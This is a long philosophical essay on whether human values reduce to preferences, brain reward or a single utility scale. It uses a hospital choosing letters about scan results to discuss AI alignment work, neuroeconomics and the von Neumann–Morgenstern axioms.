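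Dominance fails for rules that accept anything good enough. Suppose the hospital permits any letter that does at least 80 percent as much good as the best one available. With the numbers from Brown's example, its decisions look like this:

| Letter | Benefit | When A, B and C are available | When A, B and D are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Permitted | Permitted |
| B | 80 | Forbidden | Permitted |
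| C | 120 | Permitted | Not available |
| D | 60 | Not available | Forbidden |

The cutoff is 96 in the first situation and 80 in the second. A ranking would have to put A above B to match the first set of decisions, but level with B to match the second. The rule is clear, and busy hospitals probably follow rules like it all the time. The benefits are already single numbers, so the problem comes entirely from the instruction to maximize.

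### The same verdicts for different reasons

Many moral theories meet all three conditions, but a match in verdicts isn't a reduction. Brown compares the worry to hiring someone to paint a red house blue. The painter instead builds an identical blue house elsewhere and leaves the red one as it was. Brown lets consequentializers meet this objection by stipulating what "the good" means. But the version of consequentialism he works with specifies only which acts are right. It doesn't include the claim that they are right because their outcomes are best, and he cites Anderson among the critics who think consequentialists get this order of explanation backward.

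We can also rewrite rankings of outcomes as duties. Immanuel Kant held, on one reading, that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone can turn Bentham's theory into a Kantian one by assuming that an act shows this respect if and only if it maximizes pleasure. If rewriting duties as rankings proved that duties are really about outcomes, this rewriting would prove the reverse. Both can't be reductions, so being able to rewrite one idea as the other doesn't show which is basic.

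The disagreement over explanation is clearest with promises. Ross and an earlier philosopher, E. F. Carritt, argued that if a broken promise makes the world worse, it does so because breaking promises is wrong. On their view, the outcome ranks low because of the duty, so its rank can't explain the duty. Christopher Howard raised a related objection using a case in which a mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. A consequentializer can agree that you shouldn't kill, but she has to say that you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't. Howard finds this self-indulgent because it makes your own innocence the reason not to kill, when the reason is surely the person you would be killing.

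Defenders of consequentializing answer that the respect owed to the victim explains why you ought to prefer not to kill her, which in turn explains why killing her is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with them and calls Howard's inference fallacious. The answer may well save consequentialism, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reduce everything to preferences. That reduction would have to start from what people happen to prefer, whereas this explanation starts from the respect owed to the victim and derives from it what you ought to prefer.

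Some moral talk is about what to feel rather than which act to choose. McElwee (2019), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialist accounts are most plausible for reasons to act, and that other central ethical concepts concern what there is reason to feel. A patient who learns that her doctor hid a diagnosis from her has reason to resent it, whether or not the resentment would do any good, and the doctor may have reason to feel guilty. A ranking of the letters the doctor could have sent her could put the right one first and still leave out why she is entitled to be angry.

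People who consequentialize for practical reasons accept such omissions. The philosopher Seth Lazar, for instance, rewrites a duty-based theory as a ranking so that he can apply the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty to it. He doesn't claim that the ranking explains the duties. This is weak reductionism. The hospital could do the same. Suppose it deducts 20 points for leaving a patient unaware of her diagnosis. If a vague phrase has a one-in-ten chance of leaving her unaware, the expected penalty is 2 points, and a draft with the phrase scores higher overall if it is 3 points kinder. Doctors who find that result unacceptable have learned either that 20 was too low or that they never meant candor to be traded for kindness.

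### Four claims about preferences in AI

Preferences have a similar role in AI research, often with little discussion of what they are supposed to explain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al.) calls this approach preferentism and divides it into four theses. The first is that people come close to maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The second is that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, and that developers should design and analyze AI systems accordingly. The last two are about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. They hold that a system serving one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

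A researcher can accept some of these theses without the others, but most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them, according to the paper. The hospital, for example, might predict patients' choices with a utility function and still refuse to use those predictions to decide what a doctor owes a patient. Strong reductionism also assumes that preferences adequately represent values. The paper's main argument against that assumption starts from how little information a preference contains.

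A preference for one option can mean a tendency to choose it, greater liking for it, or a considered judgment that it is better. These can differ, as when a patient picks the warm letter, enjoys neither, and thinks on reflection that the blunt one was better. In all three senses, "preferred" is what philosophers call a thin concept, because it means only that one option ranks above another.

People explain their preferences with words like "honest", "helpful" and "cruel". Philosophers call such concepts thick because they both describe and evaluate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences by applying these concepts to their options. It proposes modeling a decision in three stages. A doctor choosing between drafts of a letter to a patient, for example, first evaluates each draft separately for candor and for kindness. She then weighs the two qualities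 against each other for this patient, which may or may not produce a complete ranking. Finally, she chooses. Her preference appears only in the second stage, so a record of it alone lacks the information needed to predict how she would judge a new kind of letter.

A preferentist could put the missing concepts back by making candor and kindness inputs to the utility function, as a weighted sum does. The paper sees much merit in this but raises two objections. First, it assumes people can always trade their values against each other, which depends on whether they can compare the options. Second, evaluative concepts are more complicated than the word "input" suggests. For example, a reader can't judge whether a letter is helpful by counting its reassuring words, but has to work out what the patient is trying to do and whether the letter gets her any closer to it.

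The complexity objection seems weaker than it did a few years ago. The paper suggests that language models may approximate the meanings of many evaluative words, and a developer could use such a model to supply the utility function's inputs, which would make the function more accurate. But the function would then depend on judgments about honesty and helpfulness, so it could hardly serve as an account of what honesty and helpfulness are.

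Consistency doesn't make preferences acceptable either. A doctor who always prefers to keep patients ignorant could satisfy every axiom of utility theory. He could use the theory to pursue his aim efficiently, but it would give him no reason to reconsider that aim. To criticize him, his colleagues have to appeal to something beyond his preferences, and if they appeal to what patients prefer, they still have to explain why he should care about that. The paper argues briefly for many theses and says that it doesn't aim to give a decisive argument for any one of them.

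### Two patients who choose the same letter

Maria and Ruth are both waiting for scan results. The hospital asks each which of two sample letters she would rather get, a candid one or a gentle one that leaves the details for later. Both choose the candid letter, so the hospital records the same preference for each. Maria trusts her doctor and likes having the facts in writing so that she and the doctor can decide together. Ruth once had a doctor who hid bad news from her, and a vague letter now makes her fear the worst.

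If an unfamiliar doctor takes over, Maria asks for the gentle letter and an appointment because she would rather not read the odds from a stranger, while Ruth wants the candid letter even more. If the hospital instead lets patients read their full records online, Ruth no longer worries that someone is hiding something, so she is happy to get the gentle letter first. Maria still wants the facts in the letter.

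| Circumstances | Maria chooses | Ruth chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Usual doctor, records closed | Candid | Candid |
| Unfamiliar doctor, records closed | Gentle | Candid |
| Usual doctor, records open | Candid | Gentle |

A reward model trained only on the choices in the first row has no basis for predicting the choices in the other rows. Asking more patients the same question wouldn't help, because their answers don't contain the information that distinguishes Maria from Ruth. A nurse who had asked each of them why she made her choice could have predicted both changes.

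A preferentist can reasonably reply that the hospital described the outcomes too coarsely. "A candid letter" covers several outcomes, such as a candid letter from a trusted doctor and one from a stranger. Maria and Ruth ranked these differently even before anything changed, so their preferences were never the same. The hospital just hadn't asked about enough of them. Utility theory allows a designer to describe outcomes as finely as she likes.

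This is correct about verdicts, but the hospital would have to find out a great deal. If ten yes-or-no circumstances could affect the choice, they combine in 1,024 ways, and a full record for one patient needs an answer for each. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the same point about long lists of comparisons, which take up enormous space and give little guidance in situations that aren't on the list. The designer therefore needs some way to generalize from a few answers, and choices alone don't provide one. In the paper's example, someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits these purchases perfectly gives apples more utility than oranges. Another, which fits equally well, gives a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Only the first helps predict what she will buy on her next trip to the shop.

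The designer can rule out the silly function by adding assumptions about what people tend to care about. If she assumes that Ruth doesn't want anyone to deceive her, a handful of Ruth's answers is enough to predict hundreds of others. But then the designer is using Ruth's reason to construct her preferences, as the critics said people do. If the designer instead avoids the word "deceive" and describes outcomes only by who signed the letter and which records were open, she is back to the long list, with no explanation of why its items belong together. The missing explanation is a worse problem for strong reductionism than the length of the list, because strong reductionism is the view that talk of deception can be explained in terms of preferences.

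Another version of the reply appeals to informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought it over. This helps when a preference depends on a mistake. If Ruth's present doctor has never hidden anything, a better-informed Ruth might not need the blunt letter. It helps less when people's values change without their learning anything. Suppose Maria, after a year of illness, comes to care more about peace of mind than about taking part in decisions. She wasn't misinformed before and isn't now, so asking what she would want with full information doesn't settle whether the hospital should follow her earlier or her later preference.

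The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have stressed that preferences can also adapt to poor treatment. A patient who has received nothing but curt letters for years may stop wanting explanations. The hospital can then satisfy her preferences completely by sending more curt letters. The preferentist can ask what she would want after a year of better letters, but that year might change her values too. To call that change an improvement, the hospital needs a view about what patients deserve.

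A hospital can still use preferences as a score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts scalar rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning trips or solving math homework, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or correctness against length. Replies about parking probably belong with these tasks, but replies about cancer often don't, because patients who make the same choice may need different things when their situation changes.

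### What alignment papers mean by values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, an audit published in August 2026, used counts from 94 research papers to check the critics' claim that preferentism dominates the field. It started with four papers on training AI systems with human feedback, each with more than 1,000 citations. A database search for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four returned 576 results. The audit sorted them by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94.

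Five of the authors annotated the papers. Two of them read each paper and filled in a form of 13 questions. The questions included whether the paper defines value, whether it treats values as preferences or as principles, and whether it uses utility maximization. Most questions offered two opposed answers and a "not applicable" option. The annotators later discussed many, but not all, of their disagreements.

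They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent, while 9 percent based values on principles. About 90 percent treated values as measurable, and 87 percent used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly. The review also found that 91 percent didn't say which group's values a system should follow. Only about 3 percent described values in the thick sense, as part of the lives of the people who hold them.

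The audit's annotators agreed more often about preferences than about monism, so the finding that most papers rely on preferences is fairly solid, but the audit is much weaker evidence of how many are monist. It reports average agreement of around 85 percent, although the 15 figures in its table average about 70. Annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, 75 percent on whether it defined value, and 54 percent on whether it was monist or pluralist. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.47 for the first question and 0.22 for each of the other two.

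The choice of papers also biases the results toward preferences. The four starting papers all concern learning from human feedback, mostly in the form of comparisons, so the papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. A search that began with work on machine ethics or legal reasoning might have found more principles. The audit acknowledges that its sample is small and that its questions are hard to answer with one of two options. It does not claim to cover the whole field, and its search stopped at 2024.

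The 82 percent also doesn't separate strong reductionists from researchers who use preferences only because they can collect them. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, one of the four starting points, claims only that its method aligns a model with the stated preferences of particular people, mostly OpenAI's labelers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

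## Check whether the human brain supplies a single reward

A strong reductionist who gives up on preferences could turn to reward in the brain, because human brains also learn from reward. If one quantity in the brain accounted for everything people care about, a developer could try to measure it and train an AI system to raise it. The hospital could then score each letter by how much reward it produces in the patient who reads it, instead of by its candor and kindness.

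This proposal runs together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One signal teaches the brain | All learning follows a single measure of how well things turned out | Different systems in the brain learn from different signals |
| One scale guides choice | Brain activity during a choice measures unlike goods in the same units | People choose without working out what each option is worth overall |
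| One quantity is what people value | More of the quantity always means more of what people care about | People care about things that the quantity leaves out |

A child may learn to read because a teacher hands out gold stars, and grow up to love novels. The reward that helped her learn is then different from what she values.

### A signal that teaches

Dopamine is a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys. At first the cells fired when a monkey got a drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that juice followed a light, the cells fired at the light and hardly reacted to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its usual rate. The cells seemed to signal a prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it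 expects.

Many learning programs use the same quantity. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the rule for one of them, called Q-learning:

Q_new = Q_old + α(R + γQ_next − Q_old)

Q_old is the current estimate of how much reward an action will bring. R is the reward that follows, Q_next is the estimate for the best action available afterward, and γ is the discount factor. Everything inside the brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α determines how far the error moves the estimate.

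Suppose a patient expects a reward of 4 from opening a message from the hospital, and the message brings good news worth 10. No further reward follows, so Q_next is 0. The error is 10 − 4 = 6, and with α at 0.5 her estimate rises to 7. A second message with equally good news produces an error of 3 and raises her estimate to 8.5. By the seventh such message, the error is about 0.1, although the news may matter to her as much as ever. The prediction error measures how much she still has to learn about the messages, so it can't measure how much she values what they say.

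The reward R doesn't shrink in this way, but it doesn't have to be what she values either. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on AI alignment, gives the example of someone who eats pizza with friends. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as the thought that it would be fun to see them. That thought is about friends, not reward. Some people chase a pleasant feeling for its own sake, but learning from reward doesn't by itself make anyone want reward.

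### One scale for money, juice and faces

Economists infer how much people value things from what they choose, and most take no position on whether anything in the brain corresponds to those values. Milton Friedman compared the people in economic models to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he knew geometry. Neuroeconomists, who study choice by measuring brain activity, often go further. According to their common currency hypothesis, the brain values unlike goods, such as an apple and an hour of rest, on a single scale and picks whichever is higher.

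Much of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. In 2012 the neuroeconomists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher pooled earlier results for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the lower middle of the forehead, and its surroundings. They found that the locations for different kinds of reward overlapped. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) extended the search to the whole brain, combining 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants and a median of 17 per study. Participants received outcomes such as money, drinks, pictures or social feedback. Theyardstick for including a comparison was that people clearly preferred one outcome to the other. Cases where researchers had inferred the preference from the brain activity itself were left out because using them would have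 been circular.

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex mostly became more active as outcomes got better. Of the 200 studies that found this response somewhere in the brain, 56 percent found it there, compared with only 16 percent of the 77 studies that found the opposite response. The front of the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain, also mostly became more active as outcomes got better. Both areas responded when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and to both money and basic rewards such as food. The anterior insula showed both kinds of response. Bartra and colleagues suggest that it may respond to anything striking, whether good or bad.

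These results show that activity in certain places reliably rises with preference. They are weaker evidence for a common scale of value, because the analysis counted how many studies reported a peak within 10 millimeters of a given point. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about four cubic centimeters, so money and juice could activate different cells inside it. The analysis also did not estimate how strongly any area responded. A later fMRI paper, *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, describes such overlap as consistent with a common scale but not sufficient to prove it.

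Some experiments test for exchange rates more directly. Walasek and Brown, who are skeptical of a common currency, describe one in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023). People traded money against the chance to see attractive faces, and activity at the back of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the rate at which they traded. Other researchers have used activity patterns for one kind of good to predict how much people value another. But studies that use only rewards can't easily separate value from attention, because better rewards also attract more attention.

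The area has other functions too. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017) pooled 466 fMRI experiments in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* and found considerable overlap between the value areas and the default mode network, a set of regions that becomes more active when people have no particular task. Activity in the area is therefore not enough to show that someone is valuing something.

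Single-cell recordings are more precise. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarizes experiments in which monkeys chose between juices while researchers recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that overlaps with the area in the human studies. Some cells tracked the value of a particular juice on offer, some tracked which juice the monkey chose, and some tracked the value of the chosen juice. Electrically stimulating the region could bias or disrupt the monkeys' choices.

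However, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats chose as before when researchers switched off the middle part of the region. Other experiments that damaged or switched off parts of the region gave conflicting results. *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum, 2021) notes that animals without this region can still make simple choices based on values they have experienced directly. The paper favors the view that the region represents the structure of a situation, which helps predict value among other things. Other regions also carry value signals, so these findings count against a single location for the scale more than against the scale itself.

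### Choosing without a stored value

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that brain activity correlates with value but doubt that the brain normally computes it. They define value strictly, as a quantity attached to an option on its own and measured on a scale shared by all goods. Researchers estimate this quantity from choices, so anything else that affects choices, such as attention or a tendency to repeat the last action, will also correlate with the estimate.

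Hayden and Niv also cite a 1999 experiment in which cells in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. The cells may have adjusted their limited range of firing to the rewards on offer. Hayden and Niv think it more likely that the firing reflected a preference between the two options, which would be the result of a comparison rather than an input to it. They propose a stricter test. If cells measure value in common units, two pictures that each promise 0.1 milliliters of juice should together produce about the same response as one picture that promises 0.2. They knew of no experiment that had tried this.

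Their main alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. In an actor-critic model, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation and calculates prediction errors. The actor uses those errors to make some actions more likely and others less. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the actor's weights may be 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always takes the third action. The model learned from rewards on a single scale, but the actor's weights don't preserve that scale, since they no longer show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

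People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv describe, participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and, separately, which of two others was less likely to lose. They then chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. Participants tended to pick the losing option, which had been the better choice in its own pair. If their brains had stored each option's value on one scale, they should have preferred the winning option. Values stored relative to each pair would also explain the choice, but those values would not be a common currency either.

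People also use shortcuts. A doctor choosing between two letters might send the more candid one if their candor scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise send the kinder one. Suppose letter P scores 8 for candor and 4 for kindness, Q scores 6 and 6, and R scores 4 and 8. She chooses Q over P and R over Q for their kindness, but P over R for its candor. Her choices are perfectly predictable, but no utility function can represent them because they form a cycle.

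Sripada (2026) replies to these arguments in detail in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. Sripada points out that the actor can learn the right actions only because total reward determines how far each weight moves. In training, gains in safety and food are measured in the same units. Learning therefore uses a common currency, even if no trace of it remains when the animal chooses.

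This reply is a good defense of the claim that one signal teaches the brain, if the brain does learn this way. But accepting it means giving up the claim that one scale guides the choice itself, at least for actions learned this way. If the reply is right, examining a patient's brain while she chose between two letters might show which one she would take, but not how much better it was for her.

Sripada has a different answer for cases where several systems in the brain disagree. One system might estimate option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another only selects B. The two outputs aren't in the same units, but the brain could still compare the systems by their past accuracy, speed and effort, and follow the better one. Sripada cites experiments in which this kind of cost-benefit model predicted behavior better than simpler rules. He gives a similar account of how people pick a shortcut,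 but concedes that once they have picked it, they don't use overall value to choose among the options. In both cases the scale measures how useful a system or shortcut is, so a developer who could read it would still not know how much candor is worth to a patient.

A last disagreement is about inconsistent choices. Suppose an employer likes two job candidates equally, one for her personality and the other for her work ethic, and then a third applies who closely resembles the first. Typically, the third candidate reduces the first's chance of being chosen more than the second's, so the second becomes the favorite. Walasek and Brown argue that a common currency would imply a fixed rate of exchange between personality and work ethic, which such shifts seem to rule out. Sripada replies that a common currency implies a fixed rate in economic utility theory, but not in a brain process. As attention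 moves between the two qualities, evidence for each candidate builds up on one scale, and the two similar candidates split the advantage whenever attention is on personality.

The reply may preserve the common currency as an account of psychology, but it makes the currency less useful as a reward. If the result depends on who else applied and where attention fell, a developer has no fixed function to copy. Sripada also describes the evidence as contested. He defines value by its role in selecting options and sets aside its links to pleasure and pain. Even if his view were entirely correct, it would not show that people value only one thing.

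### Where the brain's reward comes from

Unlike an artificial learner, an animal has no programmer to write its reward function. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) points out that the environment doesn't evaluate even food or water, so the animal has to do that itself. In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), the psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield favor theories in which animals track several internal states and try to bring each closer to a desired level.

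Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical version. Each bodily variable, such as water or temperature, is one dimension of a space, and the body has an ideal point in it. The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the distance D to that point:

r = D_before − D_after

Say a patient is 6 units short of water and 8 units short of food. Her straight-line distance from her ideal point is √(6² + 8²) = 10 units. A drink that makes up all the missing water leaves her 8 units away, so its reward is 2. If she had already eaten, the same drink would have taken her from 6 units away to 0, so its reward would have been 6. Another drink that took her 6 units past her ideal water level would have a negative reward.

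A single reward can therefore account for several needs, as long as it depends on the state of the whole body. The model is harder to extend to everything people value. Thirst stops when the body's water reaches a certain level, but it isn't clear what ideal level a patient is trying to reach when she wants to know the truth about her scan.

Other models keep the needs separate. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (2018) explains that a single learner runs into trouble because the number of situations it has to learn about grows exponentially with the number of things it tracks. If each of ten things can be in three conditions, there are 59,049 combinations. Ten separate learners, each with its own reward and only one thing to track, have three conditions each to learn about.

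Separate learners share one body, so something has to decide what the body does. A designer can add up the learners' estimates, but the estimates must then be in the same units, which brings back a common scale when the choice is made. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* instead describes a model in which the needs compete. Each need has a group of simulated brain cells that becomes more active as the need grows and suppresses the other groups. The model also pools the needs into two totals, one for approach and one for avoidance, rather than a single sum. If human brains work like this, they have many teaching signals, and a doctor who feels torn between candor and kindness may not be consulting any overall score. But these models show only that a brain could work this way.

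### Serving reward or serving desires

In *AI alignment and human reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) asks whether AI systems should serve a single reward function if neuroscientists found one in every human brain. He starts from the proposal that AI systems should learn what people value and act on it, and objects that people value things in several ways. They make choices, and they have desires and beliefs about what is good. Their brains may also store estimates of how rewarding an action will be, and they may have a reward function, which Butlin describes as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food and some kinds of social contact are rewards in this sense, and injury is a negative reward. Books, ice cream and particular friends are not rewards, because people have to learn to value them.

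This is probably the best case for reducing human values to reward. According to Butlin, the reward function describes a person's most fundamental values in the sense that she learns all the others from it. But what a person values can differ from the reward that led her to value it. Suppose a woman came to love books because her father read to her and she enjoyed his company. An AI system that served her desires would bring her the books, but one that served her reward function could replace them with anything equally rewarding.

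Butlin proposes testing any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Reward does fairly well at first. If social reward requires real friendship, a high-reward life includes friends. Psychologists also think people have a built-in motivation to learn and explore, so such a life would probably include knowledge and skill.

Butlin's doubts begin with the boundary between a person and her environment. In the standard theory, reward reaches the learner from outside. But an animal's brain produces its own reward signal, so electrically stimulating the right cells might produce a high-reward life without friends or knowledge. Many philosophers think that a life of simulated experiences would not be a good one, however pleasant, and Butlin treats that judgment as a warning sign rather than a proof. A hedonist might accept such a life,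 but anyone who rejects it has a reason to deny that reward is the only thing people value, even if they learned everything they know through reward.

Butlin also notes that pleasure may not be the same thing as reward, and that most researchers think humans have several systems for learning values. If those systems use different reward functions, a person has no single reward function to serve. People may not have reward functions at all if Juechems and Summerfield are right to question the whole framework.

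### Values in the questions people ask

Aronowitz argues that even a complete account of reward would miss some of what people value. She imagines Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish home and later became an atheist. Neither Masha's feelings nor her conscious thoughts now favor separating meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have eaten something else.

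The question divides the possible lunches into options. In reinforcement learning, such a division of situations and actions is called a state space, and a learner can estimate rewards only for the options in its state space. Aronowitz concludes that Masha's old values remain in her state space, although her present rewards don't reflect them.

A reductionist can answer that dividing up possibilities is just a means of getting reward. Aronowitz agrees that this could be true in principle, because a mind could work out from its values and expectations which distinctions are worth drawing. Its state space would then add nothing to its values. But people's divisions also depend on things like the layout of buildings, the presence of certain people, and past beliefs, so no one could recover them from a person's current rewards alone.

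Aronowitz restricts the argument to minds with limited computing power. In Richard Jeffrey's framework, which Demski used to attach utilities to events, splitting an event into cases never changes its utility, so an ideal agent would choose the same lunch whichever question it asked. One could also object that Masha is left with a habit rather than a value. Aronowitz replies that a full explanation of Masha's choices has to include it. That may be right as psychology, but a system that plans Masha's meals could still reasonably follow the values she holds now over the ones she has disavowed.

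The argument matters in practice even if these divisions are habits. Suppose two doctors have to break bad news. One considers whether to write a blunt letter or a gentle one, and the other considers whether to write or to phone. They may care equally about candor and kindness and still treat the same patient differently. If the hospital trains its assistant on the first doctor's ratings of letters, the reward won't reflect whether she would have preferred to phone.

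## Check whether the options can be ranked on one scale

A hospital can train its assistant on one number without settling what value is or how the brain handles it. But the hospital has to be able to rank the letters the assistant might send, and the ranking has to fit on a single numerical scale. In their utility theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking fits on such a scale exactly when it meets four conditions, or axioms. Conflicts between values can violate any of the four.

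### Four conditions for a utility function

The theorem covers gambles as well as certain outcomes, which matters here because nobody knows in advance how a patient will react to a letter. Here X ≻ Y means that the hospital prefers X to Y, X ~ Y means that it is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y means that it either prefers X or is indifferent. The gamble pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. In the table, p and q are strictly between 0 and 1.

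| Axiom | In words | In symbols | A conflict that can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options have a ranking, if only a tie | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | Candor and kindness favor different letters, and nothing settles which matters more |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over from pair to pair | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Candor decides some pairs and kindness others, so the ranking runs in a circle |
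| Independence | Mixing the same third option into two others doesn't change their order | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z | People value certainty for its own sake |
| Continuity | A small enough chance of something worse, or better, doesn't reverse a ranking | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q | One value has absolute priority over another |

A ranking meets all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the option with the higher average utility always ranks higher. The proof also suggests how to find the utilities. A doctor names the best and the worst letter in a group and gives them utilities of 1 and 0. For any letter in between, she imagines a gamble that yields either the best letter or the worst, and says what chance of the best would make the gamble exactly as good to her as the letter itself. If she says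 0.7 for a blunt but accurate letter, its utility is 0.7. Starting from numbers other than 1 and 0 would only shift or rescale the utilities, because every other utility function for the same ranking has the form aU + b, with a greater than 0.

A reward has to meet a further condition about time, but Abel and colleagues point out that it can't avoid these four.

The doctor whose shortcut made her choices run in a circle broke transitivity. The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If having nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

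0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million)

and the second requires the reverse. A hospital would show the same pattern if it accepted a less helpful letter to eliminate the last 1 percent of a risk, but not to bring the risk from 90 percent down to 89. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four axioms and considers such preferences irrational. Whether or not he is right, a hospital that has them can't express them as an average of utilities.

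### Ranking without a unit

Ruth Chang explains in *Hard Choices* (2017) that we may be able to rank two things even if they are incommensurable in some respect, meaning that no unit measures both of them in that respect. No unit measures how much a slice of apple pie or a lifetime achievement contributes to a person's well-being, but the achievement clearly contributes more. This weakens the frequent objection that candor and kindness have no common unit. For example, any doctor would rather send a curt letter with the right diagnosis than a warm one with the wrong diagnosis.

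Completeness alone rules out only incomparable values, although Abel and colleagues write that a reward rules out incommensurable ones too. If a hospital's rankings of gambles also meet the other three axioms, the theorem gives a scale with a unit, even if nobody had one before. A pluralist can accept this scale because it only measures how the hospital ranks gambles.

A doctor's preferences can be complete even though she could never compare every possible pair of letters. Abel and colleagues mention that the economist Robert Aumann criticized completeness for what it requires of people, but Gustafsson answers that the doctor only needs to be disposed to rank two letters if she compares them, as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. Her preferences are incomplete only if she compares two letters and still finds neither at least as good as the other.

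### A slightly better letter

The hospital's doctors read the candid draft about the scan (A) and the kind draft (B), and think neither is the better reply to this patient. They could mean that the drafts are equally good, in which case completeness holds and both drafts can be given the same score.

To find out, someone rewords one sentence of A so that the patient can tell what the odds refer to. The doctors agree that the new draft, A+, is better than A, but they still don't think it is better than B. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B too, because it is better than A. So A and B are not equally good, and since neither is better than the other, the doctors' ranking is incomplete.

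Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. She traces it to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who published a version in 1974, and notes that Leonard Savage used a similar test in 1954 to distinguish indifference from preference. She adds that all the comparisons must be in the same respect. If the hospital enclosed a free parking voucher with A, the patient would be better off, but A would be no better as a reply to her question, so the argument wouldn't apply.

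People seem to make such judgments. Chang cites experimental work in support, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites two other studies in which people's preferences were incomplete.

The sum of the reviewers' scores can't represent a gap. A and B tie at 13, but if the reworded sentence raises A's candor score from 9 to 10, A+ beats B by 14 to 13. An assistant that maximizes the sum will then always send A+, although the doctors have no preference between A+ and B. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the same concern on a larger scale, warning that AI systems with complete preferences might steer people toward particular careers or forms of society before they have decided which they prefer.

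### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Philosophers disagree about what such a gap is. There may be no gap at all if A is better or worse than B and the doctors don't know enough about the patient to tell which. They could then reasonably be unsure about A+ too, since a small improvement doesn't remove much ignorance.

Chang replies with cases in which the person choosing can hardly be wrong. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to her. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better to her than the sorbet. She isn't missing any information about what tastes good to her. For choices that people could more easily get wrong, Chang argues that they need only practical certainty, meaning enough confidence for what is at stake. You can keep walking to work if you're fairly confident that you turned off the kitchen lights, but you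 would need more confidence that you hadn't left a baby in the car.

The letter about the scan is a harder case for Chang than the desserts. A doctor has no special authority on how a patient will react, and the stakes are high, so ignorance may well explain a good part of the doctors' hesitation. The hospital could test this by asking doctors who know the patient well. If they still can't rank the letters and don't prefer A+ to B, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation.

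The philosopher John Broome proposes instead that the comparison is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and it may likewise be indeterminate whether one letter is better than another. A small improvement would leave A in the same borderline area, just as losing one more hair doesn't settle whether a man is bald. Chang objects that if it were indeterminate which letter to send, a doctor could rationally choose arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, she calls indeterminacy the least plausible explanation but acknowledges that many philosophers disagree.

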